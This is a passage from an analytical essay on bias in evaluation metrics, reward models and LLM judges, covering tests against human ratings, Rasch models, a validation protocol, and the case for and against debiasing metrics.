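| Debiased language model (BERTScore) | Absolute gap 4.39 → 2.09 | 0.796 → 0.794 | A debiased version of the model | Yes |
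| Adapters (BLEURT) | Absolute gap 29.97 → 10.46 | 0.766 → 0.807 | Lists of gendered words, 800,000 examples | Yes |
| CLIPScore plus CIDEr | Biased concepts 54.86% → 0% | 51.5 → 53.8 | References that state the gender | Yes |
| FairQE (CometKiwi 22) | Feminine-to-masculine ratio 0.985 → 0.994 | 0.743 → 0.812 | Calls to an LLM for each translation | Yes |
| Training with cues in worse answers | Lower, on 12 kinds of cue | Largely unchanged | Ranked answers and a model to rewrite them | Yes |
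| Fairness constraints in training | Parity difference 0.037 → 0.007 (employment data) | 87.7% → 88.9% | Group labels for the training data | Yes |
| Subtracting a predicted attribute (HPSv3) | Correlation 0.33 → 0.09 | Not reported | A model that predicts the attribute | Yes |
| CLEAM (StyleGAN2) | Error in the share of women 4.98% → 0.62% | Does not apply | The classifier's accuracy for each group | No |
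| Prediction-powered inference | Average error removed, apart from chance | Follows the human average by design | A random sample of human ratings for each group | No |

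## Checking a metric against human judgement

Researchers who debias a metric usually check that its scores still correlate with human ratings. If the correlation stays high, they conclude that the metric still measures quality. But a high correlation doesn't show that a metric is fair, and a lower correlation after debiasing doesn't always mean that the metric got worse.

### How little a bias changes the correlation

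Suppose a metric's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Now give the metric a strong bias on 5% of the outputs, so that it adds one standard deviation if the output fits a stereotype and subtracts one if it goes against it, whatever the quality. This raises the variance of the scores from 1 to 1.05 and leaves their covariance with the ratings at 0.80, so the new correlation is

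0.80 / √1.05 ≈ 0.78

On those outputs, a stereotyped version scores two standard deviations higher than an equally good counterpart, so in best-of-N selection it would beat many outputs that are clearly better. Yet the correlation with human ratings falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. With 500 rated outputs, the standard error of a correlation near 0.80 is about 0.016, so the fall is only slightly larger than one standard error. A researcher who has only the biased metric would see the 0.78 but would not have the 0.80 to compare it with.

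A correlation doesn't change if a metric scores everything too low by the same amount. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Each judge's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. But the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, a 219-point difference that the correlations don't reflect.

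Agreement about whole systems is even weaker evidence. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites a study of conversational systems in which automatic and human judgements ranked the systems identically, but their agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. This matters for filtering and best-of-N selection, which depend on individual scores.

There is also direct evidence that more accurate models are not always fairer. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared the RewardBench results of 24 models with their results on social tests. A model's benchmark score correlated at 0.80 with its accuracy on questions about safety, morality and ethics that have an agreed answer. The score's correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion, but −0.37 for gender. Its correlation with the size of the gender bias on another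 dataset was −0.09.

A high rank on the benchmark was no reason to expect less gender bias. But the result doesn't show that better reward models stereotype women and men more, because with only 24 models, any correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

### When the raters share the bias

In the example above, the raters were neutral. Suppose instead that they share the metric's preference, and that it also shifts their ratings of the same 5% of outputs by one standard deviation. The shared shift adds 0.05 to the covariance, so the biased metric correlates with the ratings at (0.80 + 0.05) / 1.05, or 0.81. Perfect debiasing of the metric lowers the correlation to 0.80 / √1.05, or 0.78.

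| | Neutral raters | Raters who share the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Biased metric | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Debiased metric | 0.80 | 0.78 |

With neutral raters, debiasing raises the correlation. With raters who share the preference, exactly the same correction lowers it. The raters needn't share all of it either. If k is their shift as a fraction of the metric's, the biased metric correlates better whenever

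(0.80 + 0.05k) / √1.05 > 0.80

which is true if k is above about 0.4. A researcher who sees the correlation fall from 0.81 to 0.78 therefore can't tell whether the debiasing damaged the metric or removed a preference that the raters share.

### Attractive faces and image quality

Experiments can test whether raters confuse quality with something irrelevant. Mannering and colleagues, who adjusted reward scores for attractiveness, first tested whether people have the same bias. They used the answers of 47 people recruited online, each of whom ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The researchers told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Participants then rated the attractiveness of each face from 0 to 100.

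The main analysis compares only the real photographs. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they ranked by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). A person's looks should not affect the ranking if the photographs are equally good as images. Asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference reduced this bias (p = 0.028) but did not remove it.

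The sample is small, and p-values don't measure how strong the preference is. The result also depends on the real photographs being equally good. Mannering and colleagues point out that none of them carried the label "blurry", but a sharp photograph can still have poor lighting. The photographs show celebrities, and a professional portrait may flatter the person and also be a better picture. The researchers also ran an AI-image detector, which usually gave the generated faces a higher probability of being fake. That supports the assumption that the real faces look more real than the generated ones, but it doesn't show that the real photographs are equally good.

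The order of the questions is another weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. Someone who has just ranked a face first may then give it a higher attractiveness rating to be consistent. Getting the attractiveness ratings from different people would rule this out.

### From raters to leaderboards and reward models

Public leaderboards for image generators compute Elo ratings from visitors' choices between two pictures. In Elo, a rating system from chess, the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate 10,000 such contests between less attractive real faces (average attractiveness 34.1) and more attractive generated faces (average 67.9).

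The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. When the researchers instead paired more attractive real faces with less attractive generated ones (63.5 against 53.7), the real faces led by only 12 points. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the difference in attractiveness was 34 points in the first comparison and 10 in the second. The researchers also selected the faces by the attractiveness ratings that participants gave after ranking them. They describe the simulation as evidence that leaderboards are vulnerable, not as an estimate of how distorted any real leaderboard is.

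To see whether reward models have the same preference, they took 100 photographs of faces and used an image editor to change one of 40 attributes at a time, such as age, hair colour or attractiveness. They then correlated the strength of each edit with the reward models' scores. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score in four of the five models trained on human preferences.

| Model | Trained on human preferences? | Correlation with attractiveness | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
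|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | Yes | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | Yes | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| CLIP | No | Not in its top five | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | No | Not in its top five | Blond hair (0.37) |

Several of the preference models started from CLIP, so the contrast with CLIP suggests that they learned this from human choices. ImageReward, the exception, learned from annotators whose instructions put the least weight on personal taste, but five models are too few to show that the instructions made the difference. An edit that makes a face more attractive may also change the makeup, skin smoothness or picture quality. HPSv3's scores still correlated with attractiveness on unedited photographs (0.35), though differences in photographic quality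 could again contribute.

A preference for attractive faces can also change which groups appear. When Mannering and colleagues used HPSv2.1 to steer 300 generated faces, a classifier's label changed from male to female for 61 of them and from female to male for only 3. Nearly all the faces that changed age looked younger.

This evidence shows that people asked about image quality can respond to something else, and that models trained on such answers are skewed in a similar way, though it doesn't prove that raters prefer a female nurse to a male one. A validation study therefore has to test its raters as well as its metric.

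### Other ways to use human judgement

Several checks are more informative than a single correlation, but each depends on an assumption of its own.

| Check | What it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reported by group | Many ratings of outputs about each group | Raters are fair to every group |
| Ratings of both members of counterfactual pairs | Pairs that competent speakers accept as equally good | Raters don't guess the purpose and hide a preference |
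| Separate questions about quality and preference | Clear instructions and more of each rater's time | Raters can keep the two apart |
| Raters from several groups | Wider recruitment and a rule for combining views | The groups don't all share the same bias |
| Challenge sets with a right answer | Tasks that settle what is correct | The items resemble normal use |

Mire and colleagues compared the accuracy of reward models in standard English and African American Language. Their labels for the better answer came from the original English texts, before translation into African American Language. Some labels were human choices, and others rested on the assumption that a strong language model writes better answers than a weak one. The test therefore measures whether a model's choices match the original labels after translation, not whether they match the judgement of people who speak the dialect.

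Correlations by group can also mislead. Suppose a metric lowers the score of every output about women by half a standard deviation. Its correlation with the ratings stays at 0.80 within each group, because subtracting a constant from every score in a group doesn't change the correlation. To find the penalty, a researcher has to report the average of score minus rating for each group.

Correlations can also differ between groups without any bias. Suppose a metric is equally precise for outputs about men and about women, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.75 in both groups, and that the human ratings are exact. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, the correlation is 0.80 for the first and 0.55 for the second.

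### Rating both members of a pair

Gao and Wan swapped the gender in captions and assumed the human ratings would stay the same. Collecting new ratings for the swapped captions would test this assumption and measure the raters' own signed gap. Each rater should see only one version, because someone who sees both may guess the purpose and rate them equally on principle. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1 on a five-point scale, 400 pairs give a standard error of 0.05, which is enough to detect an average preference of a tenth of a point or slightly more.

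These ratings also solve the problem of the falling correlation. A researcher can average the ratings of the two versions and use the average as the quality score for both. Since the two versions then have the same target, a metric can't gain by favouring one of them, even if every rater does. In the example with biased raters, the debiased metric would again have the higher correlation. The method works only if the two versions are equally good. For the Icelandic pairs with invented feminine nouns, averaging would hide a difference in quality that raters were right to notice.

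Asking separate questions is cheaper, but a rater's overall impression may affect every answer, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli found this effect in LLM judges that scored five aspects of an essay in one reply. When he had six of the cheaper judges score each aspect in a separate reply, the median correlation between aspects, after controlling for the essay's overall quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Trained human graders showed the effect too. A survey that asks about fidelity and liking on the same screen may therefore record the same opinion twice, so it would be safer to ask the two questions in separate sessions or to ask different people.

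### Whose judgement counts

An LLM sometimes replaces the raters altogether, which raises the question of whose judgement it reproduces. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open-weight models with 971 annotators who had rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets or the offensiveness of online comments. They compared whole distributions of ratings instead of averages, which can hide disagreement within a group. In one of their examples, four men rated the offensiveness of a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3 on a five-point scale, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the men agree with one another much more than the women do.

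When not told whom to imitate, the models came closest to White and college-educated annotators. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the instruction-tuned models were on average 0.047 closer to White annotators than to Black ones, which is equivalent to moving nearly a fifth of the ratings by one point on the five-point scale. The gap may be partly due to the data. Each text had only about six ratings, so the Black annotators' distribution for a text often comes from one or two people. When Occhipinti and colleagues matched the numbers of annotators, the gaps shrank, but the order stayed the same for the instruction-tuned models.

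Telling a model to answer as a member of a group didn't solve the problem. For Black annotators, it moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings further from the annotators' own, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. Black annotators did rate comments as more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings of offensiveness were almost the same as the average, but telling the models to answer as women raised their ratings by 0.039. So prompting is a poor replacement for recruiting people from the groups concerned. The study used no ratings of translations or images, where the differences between groups may be larger or smaller.

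Researchers who recruit a mixed panel must still decide how to combine its ratings. Suppose 80 raters from one group give an answer 4 out of 5 on average, and 20 from another give it 2. The average across all raters is 3.6, while the average that counts the groups equally is 3.0. If the answer is about the second group, or only its members will use it, there is a case for using that group's average of 2.0. Researchers can't choose between these by a statistical method, so they should state the rule in advance and publish the figures for each group. Elle's results on reward models and opinion surveys raise the same question of whose views a score should represent.

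A mixed panel also doesn't remove a bias that all its members share. If both women and men expect nurses to be women, recruiting equal numbers of each won't make the average rating neutral.

### Tests with a right answer

Challenge sets don't depend on the raters' taste, because they use cases where the task determines what is correct. If an English sentence contains "her", a translation with a masculine noun for the same person is wrong, whatever raters prefer. Zaranis and colleagues used challenge sets of this kind for translation, and Qiu and colleagues built theirs for photographs.

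Such a test can still go wrong for reasons unrelated to bias. Zaranis and colleagues suspect that MetricX scored masculine and feminine translations almost equally because its training included synthetic data in which reference translations had perfect scores. The test also used professional translations, so the metric may have given both versions high scores because of the type of text. Testing on machine translations as well would show whether this happened.

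The wording of the prompt can matter even more. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave reward models pairs of short descriptions, one of an acceptable act and the other of an unacceptable one. One of the strongest models chose correctly in 39.4% of pairs with the original prompt and in 99.6% when the prompt gave an explicit instruction. A researcher who had used only the first prompt would have wrongly blamed the model for a flaw in the test.

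A metric can also pass a challenge set by doing one thing well. One that only checked whether the pronouns were right would get every item correct but be useless for judging translations. Challenge sets therefore have to be used alongside the correlation with human ratings, not in place of it.

### Harsher at equal quality

Examiners test for a closely related problem called differential item functioning, in which equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. A difference between the groups' average results isn't enough to show this, because one group may know more.

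*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this to a benchmark that tests whether language models refuse harmful requests. Closed models passed 77.6% of the items on average, and open-weight models passed 50.7%. That gap may reflect a real difference in ability, so the study matches the models on their estimated ability to refuse and tests whether some items are still harder for one group.

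Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the general condition, which psychologists call measurement invariance:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here F is the distribution of the score X, ξ is the true value of what the test measures, and g is the group. They discuss personality tests for language models, but for a metric we can take ξ to be an output's quality and g to be the group it mentions. The condition then requires outputs of the same quality to have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they mention.

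Suppose a rater gives every good output 75 points and every poor one 45. If 80 of 100 outputs about men are good, but only 40 of 100 outputs about women are good, the averages are 69 and 57. The rater is fair despite this gap, because they give outputs of equal quality the same score. Suppose a second rater scores the outputs about men the same way but gives good outputs about women 65 and poor ones 35. This rater is 10 points harsher on outputs about women, whose average falls to 47. The gap between the averages is now 22 points, which overstates the rater's bias by 12 points.

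In practice nobody knows which outputs are good. Rasch models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, estimate quality and harshness together from many ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version with several components:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ − β

Pₖ is the probability that a rater chooses category k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that they choose the next category down. In a study of output quality, θ would be the output's quality, δ how hard it is to get a high rating on this question, and α the rater's general severity. τₖ is the threshold for category k, and β is the rater's extra severity towards the group that the output mentions.

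In a simple case, a question has only two answers, "good" and "poor", and δ and τ are zero. A rater with α = 0.5 scores an output with θ = 1. If the output mentions a man and β is 0, the right-hand side is 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of "good". If the rater has a β of 0.8 for women, the right-hand side for an equally good output about a woman is −0.3, which gives a 43% chance of "good".

Sachdeva and Boudol applied the model to nine LLMs that rated how hateful 5,990 online comments were. They estimated β for each LLM and each of 14 groups that the comments targeted, and 82 of the 126 values differed significantly from zero. All nine LLMs rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their general severity would predict, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than it would predict.

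Their results also show that agreement between raters doesn't guarantee a reliable answer scale. The LLMs agreed well with one another on whether comments called for violence (0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the thresholds for that question were out of order, so a stronger answer such as "strongly agree" didn't reliably indicate more than "agree".

### Why these models need an anchor

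A Rasch model can't detect harshness that all the raters share. Adding 0.8 to every rater's β for women has the same effect on the ratings as subtracting 0.8 from the θ of every output about women, so no amount of data could distinguish the two cases.

Sachdeva and Boudol avoid this problem by fixing θ and δ at values estimated from human ratings. Each β then measures how an LLM differs from the human raters, not from the truth. If the raters overlooked some of the hatred in comments about Muslims, an LLM that recognised it would appear biased.

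A further problem with matching outputs on a human rating is that random error in the ratings can make an unbiased metric seem biased. Suppose outputs about men have an average quality of 60 and those about women 50, and half of the variance in each group's ratings is error. Among outputs rated 55, the expected true quality is then 57.5 for men and 52.5 for women, because a rating far from its group's average is likely to be partly error. A perfect metric would therefore score the outputs about men 5 points higher on average.

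Sunkavalli dealt with the same effect, known as regression to the mean, by using two human graders. He grouped essays by the first grader's scores and compared the LLM judges' scores with the second grader's. On Brazilian essays with only one human score, the judges had seemed too generous to weak writers and too harsh on strong ones. With two graders, the pattern held on two of four sets of English essays, disappeared on one and reversed on another. A second independent rating would also prevent the false 5-point difference when checking a metric, but it wouldn't help if both raters shared a prejudice.

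Counterfactual pairs provide an anchor that doesn't depend on the raters' opinion of the group. If both members of a pair are equally good by construction, a researcher can give them the same θ and estimate β even if everyone shares the bias. The speakers who check the pairs still have to judge them correctly, but they answer a narrower question than the raters do, such as whether both sentences are grammatical and have the same meaning apart from the group.

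Rasch models can also help find the outputs on which a judge is unreliable. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to the ratings of 17 LLMs. The two models' estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37. The researchers then measured how far the ratings of each aspect of a summary strayed from the model's predictions, and treated large deviations as a sign that the case was hard to judge. These deviations had a correlation of only 0.15 between people and LLMs.

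Random error in the ratings would also make this correlation low, but the difference between LLMs and people depended on what they were judging. Checking whether a summary was consistent with its source was hard for the LLMs in 74.7% of cases and for people in 50.8%, while judging coherence was harder for people. A wrong pronoun is a small inconsistency with the source, so an LLM judge may miss it even if its overall ratings agree well with human ones. This is a guess, because Cong and colleagues didn't test gender.

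### A protocol for a debiased metric

The checks can be combined into one procedure. No published study appears to have tried the steps marked "untested" on a debiased metric.

1. Before collecting data, write down which groups and uses the test covers, whether each input requires equal scores or a right answer, and how much accuracy the debiasing may cost. Sunkavalli registered his hypotheses and decision rules in advance for the essay judges, and reported the predictions that failed.

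2. If the metric is an LLM judge, check that its scores are stable. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, add typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to the judge's prompt. They compare the judge with people only if its precision varies by less than 10% between prompts and at least 70% of the variance in its estimates of quality reflects real differences.

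3. Measure the absolute and signed gaps before and after debiasing, on counterfactual pairs that played no part in it. Competent speakers should first confirm that the members of each pair are equally good. For comparison, measure how much the scores change after harmless substitutions, such as "Tuesday" for "Wednesday" (untested). An absolute gap no larger than this needs no further reduction.

4. Run a challenge set and report the accuracy for each group before and after. This reveals a metric that has become fairer only by ignoring gender.

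5. Collect human ratings of both members of each pair, with different raters for each version and raters from several groups (untested). Ask about quality and preference separately, and calculate the raters' own signed gap.

6. Calculate two correlations before and after debiasing (untested). The first uses only outputs that mention no group. A fall there is real damage, since the raters' views of a group can't explain it. The second uses the pairs, with the average rating of the two versions as the quality of both.

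7. Try the metric in its intended use. Qiu and colleagues did this when they trained a captioning model on the sum of CLIPScore and CIDEr and counted its gender errors. For a filter, the equivalent is to compare the shares of equally good outputs that it discards for each group.

8. Keep a fixed set of outputs and score it again whenever the metric or the model behind it changes. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of five changes in severity between versions, while the smallest change needed about 100. Detecting a change that affects only one of two groups would take roughly four times as many outputs, unless they are matched pairs (untested).

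Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of ratings needed for group averages, but it can't replace step 5, since it inherits the raters' bias.

The raters' own gap helps to explain a fall in the ordinary correlation, which uses the unaveraged ratings of the pairs. Suppose this correlation falls after debiasing, while the metric's signed gap shrinks, its accuracy on the challenge set holds up for every group, and both correlations in step 6 stay the same. If the raters also prefer the stereotyped versions, successful debiasing would produce this fall. If they show no preference, the fall needs another explanation, such as a correction that overshot, so that the metric now scores the counterparts higher.

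## Should metrics be debiased?

The argument for debiasing a metric has four premises:

1. Some metrics score stereotyped outputs higher when nothing in the task justifies it.
2. Selection and training pass this preference on to the outputs that people see.
3. A quality score should reflect only quality.
4. Debiasing works, and works better than the alternatives.

Anyone who accepts all four should debias the metrics they use. The first two hold up fairly well, but the last two need more qualification.

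### Is the preference real?

One reason for doubt is that a test can create the bias it is meant to detect. Xu measured how four image metrics respond to skin lightness, using three measurements for each metric, and compared the results on generated and real faces. Only two of the 12 comparisons showed a significant effect in the same direction on both kinds of face, and both effects were weaker on real faces, while four other effects reversed direction. Abdel Magid and colleagues had themselves rejected skin tone as a measure of race because estimates of it depended too much on lighting.

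Tests on text are less exposed to this problem, because replacing "he" with "she" leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. When BERTScore scored such pairs differently, it mostly favoured the stereotype. Most quality-estimation metrics scored masculine translations higher, but a preference for masculine forms is different from a preference for stereotypes. A safer premise is that some metrics favour one group when nothing in the task justifies it. Since that won't necessarily be true of every metric, developers still have to test their own.

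### How a small gap grows

One objection to debiasing is that the gaps, though real, are too small to matter. Suppose outputs about two groups are equally good, but the metric scores one group 0.2 higher on average. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what share of each group's outputs passes at different score cutoffs.

| Share kept overall (about) | Favoured group | Other group | Ratio |
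|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.6% | 88.1% | 1.04 |
| 50% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 1.17 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 8.4% | 1.42 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.76% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.07% | 2.0 |

The gap is the same in every row. A filter that removes only the worst outputs barely changes the mix, but one that keeps only the top thousandth keeps twice as many from the favoured group. Strict filters are used in practice. For example, a threshold of 6.5 on the LAION predictor keeps about one in 1,900 of the images that scored at least 4.5.

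The same calculation can be run backwards on the translation filter that Zaranis and colleagues tested, which kept 75% of masculine translations and 63% of feminine ones. If scores are normally distributed, those rates imply a gap of about 0.34 standard deviations. With that gap, a filter set to keep only translations near the top 1% would keep about 1.6% of the masculine ones and 0.6% of the feminine ones.

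In best-of-N selection, the effect of a bias depends on how much the candidates differ in other ways. If a developer draws one output from each group at random, the favoured one wins about 56% of the time. Candidates for a single prompt may be more alike, and if their scores vary only a fifth as much, the favoured one wins 76% of the time. This may explain why, in Xu's tests, HPSv2's choices among four versions of the same generated face were 14.3 degrees darker than random ones, even though its scores for the darker and lighter versions differed by only a few thousandths of a point. On real faces, its choices were 4.3 degrees lighter.

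Training can go further than selection. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original generator, with a weight β. If the groups' scores differ only by a constant Δ, the best solution multiplies the odds of the favoured group by

e^(Δ/β)

With Δ = 0.2, a generator that initially produced both groups equally often would produce the favoured group 55% of the time if β = 1 and 88% of the time if β = 0.1.

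The strength of the optimisation helps to explain why the measured effects range from slight to severe. Qiu and colleagues trained their captioning model on their photographs for one pass with a very small learning rate, and its gender error rate rose by half a percentage point. Abdel Magid and colleagues adjusted the noise behind each picture 100 times in the direction that raised its score, and under two of the rewards most of the non-White people came to appear White. The tasks also differ, so optimisation strength is only part of the explanation.

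### Is the common case more accurate?

Abdel Magid and colleagues found that reward models' preferences between women's and men's faces tended to follow the share of women in each occupation. They count this as a fault, but one could reasonably argue that favouring the common case is part of being accurate.

Suppose nine in ten nurses are women, and a translator who doesn't know a nurse's gender must choose between the Italian feminine "infermiera" and masculine "infermiere". Always choosing the feminine form would be wrong for one nurse in ten, while choosing at random would be wrong for about half. A metric that favours the feminine form therefore leads to fewer mistakes than one that favours neither.

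But all of those mistakes involve male nurses. A coin flip makes more mistakes but spreads them equally over women and men. Whether it matters more to make fewer errors or to spread them equally is a question of values that labour statistics can't resolve. A translator can often avoid the choice by giving both forms or using a neutral one.

The defence is weaker for generated images. A picture of "a nurse" usually shows nobody in particular, so neither gender is incorrect. Only a set of pictures can be accurate, by showing each gender in realistic proportions, and a metric that prefers one gender in single pictures works against that. If it favours the more common gender, best-of-N selection can nearly remove the other, while equal scores leave the generator's proportions unchanged. So even someone who wants realistic proportions should score each picture without bias and check the proportions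 separately.

### Should a preference model report what people prefer?

PickScore is meant to predict which picture a user will choose. If users favour one group, removing that preference from the metric makes its predictions worse. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) write in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* that such models "do what they claimed", and that the task itself is the problem.

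The comparison with a poll works if someone only wants to know what people choose. But developers use the scores to decide what other people will see, and they call them a measure of quality. Taylor and colleagues describe this as treating a descriptive measure as a prescriptive one. For example, people may well prefer images with attractive faces, but an attractive face doesn't make an image a better picture of a doctor.

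Preference models also don't reflect people's preferences exactly. Guo and colleagues point out that nearly 89% of the annotators for HPSv3 were between 18 and 40. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and the training used only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. These filters removed most of the disagreement. The LAION predictor loses disagreement too, because it learned only from the average vote for each picture. The photography dataset behind much of its training also records how the votes were spread, and the dataset's creators found that unconventional photographs divided the voters.

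A reward model's general preferences can override what a user asks for. Guo and colleagues rewrote 300 prompts to request features that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or a bleak mood. They had reward models score two pictures against each rewritten prompt, one made from that prompt and one from the original. A language model judged which picture fitted the rewritten prompt better, and its choices agreed well with those of human raters. HPSv3 gave the better-fitting picture the higher score in only 38.1% of cases, whereas CLIP did so in 91.3%. In a simpler test with happy and angry faces, HPSv3 picked the angry face for a prompt describing anger 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP, which was trained to match images with text but not to predict preferences.

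If the prompt doesn't specify a person's group, a quality score can and should ignore the group. But no beauty score is neutral, because beauty is a matter of taste. Guo and colleagues note that fairness research usually assumes a correct distribution of groups, whereas style depends only on what the user wants. Debiasing can stop a beauty score from favouring a group, but it can't make the score measure only quality.

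### Losing the ability to notice errors

The most obvious risk of debiasing is that it makes a metric insensitive to gender, so that the metric no longer penalizes a translation that calls a woman a man. But low bias and sensitivity to gender errors do not have to conflict. Among the metrics least biased on ambiguous sentences, Zaranis and colleagues found one, the larger MetricX 23, that also reliably distinguished correct from incorrect gender forms on clear ones. Its nearly equal scores on the ambiguous sentences may come from a quirk of its training, so it does not prove that debiasing can achieve the same result. FairQE's correction, however, did raise accuracy on clear sentences. The risk is a good reason to run a challenge set before and after debiasing, but not to leave the bias in place.

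### Hidden or removed?

A correction may also make a bias harder to measure without removing it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed this for word embeddings of an older kind, in which each word has one fixed vector. Earlier researchers had defined the gender bias of a word w by its projection on the difference between two vectors:

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

A word has a positive bias if its vector lies closer to "he" than to "she". One debiasing method changes the vectors of neutral words such as "nurse" until their bias is zero. Another trains new vectors that concentrate gender information in one coordinate, which users can then drop.

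Both methods greatly reduce the bias by this definition, but they leave most words about as similar to one another as before. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg used an algorithm to sort the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two clusters, without giving it gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the original bias of 4,000 others.

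| | First method: before | First method: after | Second method: ordinary vectors | Second method: debiased vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts the original bias | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Guessing would give about 50%. Male names also remained significantly associated with career words, and female names with family words. The researchers conclude that existing methods mostly hide the bias.

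A debiased metric can be defended in two ways. First, traces of gender can remain without affecting the scores, which are all that matter for a metric. A classifier trained to find these traces will use patterns that the metric may not use. Second, some of the remaining structure is meaning. "Nurse" should be close to "caregiver", and a metric that lost this similarity would be worse at recognising paraphrases.

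These replies don't fully protect BERTScore, because it calculates its scores from the kind of similarity that survived. A debiased version that treats "she" and "he" equally after "nurse" might still score "the nurse put on a blouse" above "the nurse put on a shirt" when the reference mentions only clothes. The adapters in *BERTScore is Unfair* may have the same problem. They were trained on data in which listed words and names were swapped, such as "Michael" for "Elizabeth", and the test for remaining bias used "she" and "he" again. BERT's vectors change with context, so the percentages for fixed vectors don't apply here, but testing with cues that were not on the list would show whether the adapters removed the association or only its effect on the listed words.

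### Attributes that nobody listed

A developer can correct only the biases that someone has thought to test. *BERTScore is Unfair* measured bias on six attributes but corrected only gender, which had the largest gaps and ready-made word lists. It doesn't report whether the correction changed the gaps for race or religion. Covering every combination of attributes is impossible, since six attributes with five groups each give 15,625 combinations.

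Some attributes are also hard to test. Xu widened or narrowed the torsos in pictures to see whether the metrics would penalise this kind of editing too, and he did not treat the results as a measure of body-type bias. Within each set of versions, the scores had a correlation of −0.396 with the amount of distortion and 0.004 with the measured width of the body, so the metrics were reacting to the damage from the editing. Testing for body-type bias would require changing someone's build without distorting the picture.

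Correcting a known bias can still be worthwhile, even if others remain undiscovered. But a developer who calls a metric "debiased" should mean only that specified gaps shrank on specified tests, and should check that gaps for other attributes didn't grow.

### Scores that no longer match earlier papers

Changing a metric also breaks comparisons with published results. Qiu and colleagues' captioning model scores 76.3 on CLIPScore and 208.5 on the sum of CLIPScore and CIDEr, both on the COCO photographs. A reader can't compare the second number with an older paper's CLIPScore.

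The sum's equal weights also did not give CIDEr and CLIPScore equal influence in this comparison. When the researchers corrected the gender errors in the captions, CIDEr rose by 14.8 points and CLIPScore fell by 0.1, so the sum's 14.7-point rise came entirely from CIDEr.

Scores were never perfectly comparable, because BERTScore's values depend on the language model it uses. A developer can give the corrected metric a new name, report both versions for a while, and rescore old outputs where those were published. The adapters' second training loss also keeps ordinary scores close to their old values. The only comparisons lost are with older systems whose outputs nobody saved, which matters for ranking but hardly at all for filtering or training.

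### The rival policies

*BERTScore is Unfair* and Qiu and colleagues favour correcting the metric. This helps wherever people already use the metric, but it requires defining the bias and checking for side effects.

Zaranis and colleagues put more weight on choosing a fairer metric and building challenge sets that expose undue preferences. They also want more varied training data, including gender-neutral translations. Choosing a metric takes less work than correcting one, but it works only if a good candidate exists, and it is easy to choose badly. They recommend CometKiwi 23 XXL over prompted language models because it makes few errors when the gender is clear. But when the gender was ambiguous, filtering with this metric discarded more of the feminine translations.

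Abdel Magid and colleagues call for better data collection and training for reward models. This would address bias closer to its source than a later correction would, but cleaning the prompts is not enough. A language model edited the prompts in HPS's training data, partly to remove bias, and HPS still ranked pictures of White people highest in the researchers' tests. Annotators' choices can introduce bias even if the prompts are neutral. Recruiting different annotators might help, though not if they share the same expectation.

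Another option is to leave the quality score unchanged and report bias separately. Qiu and colleagues list gender errors beside caption scores, and Zaranis and colleagues plot each metric's error rate against its distance from equal treatment. This keeps scores comparable with earlier results and shows readers what a combined score would hide. But it doesn't change which outputs a filter discards, and developers can ignore the bias figures.

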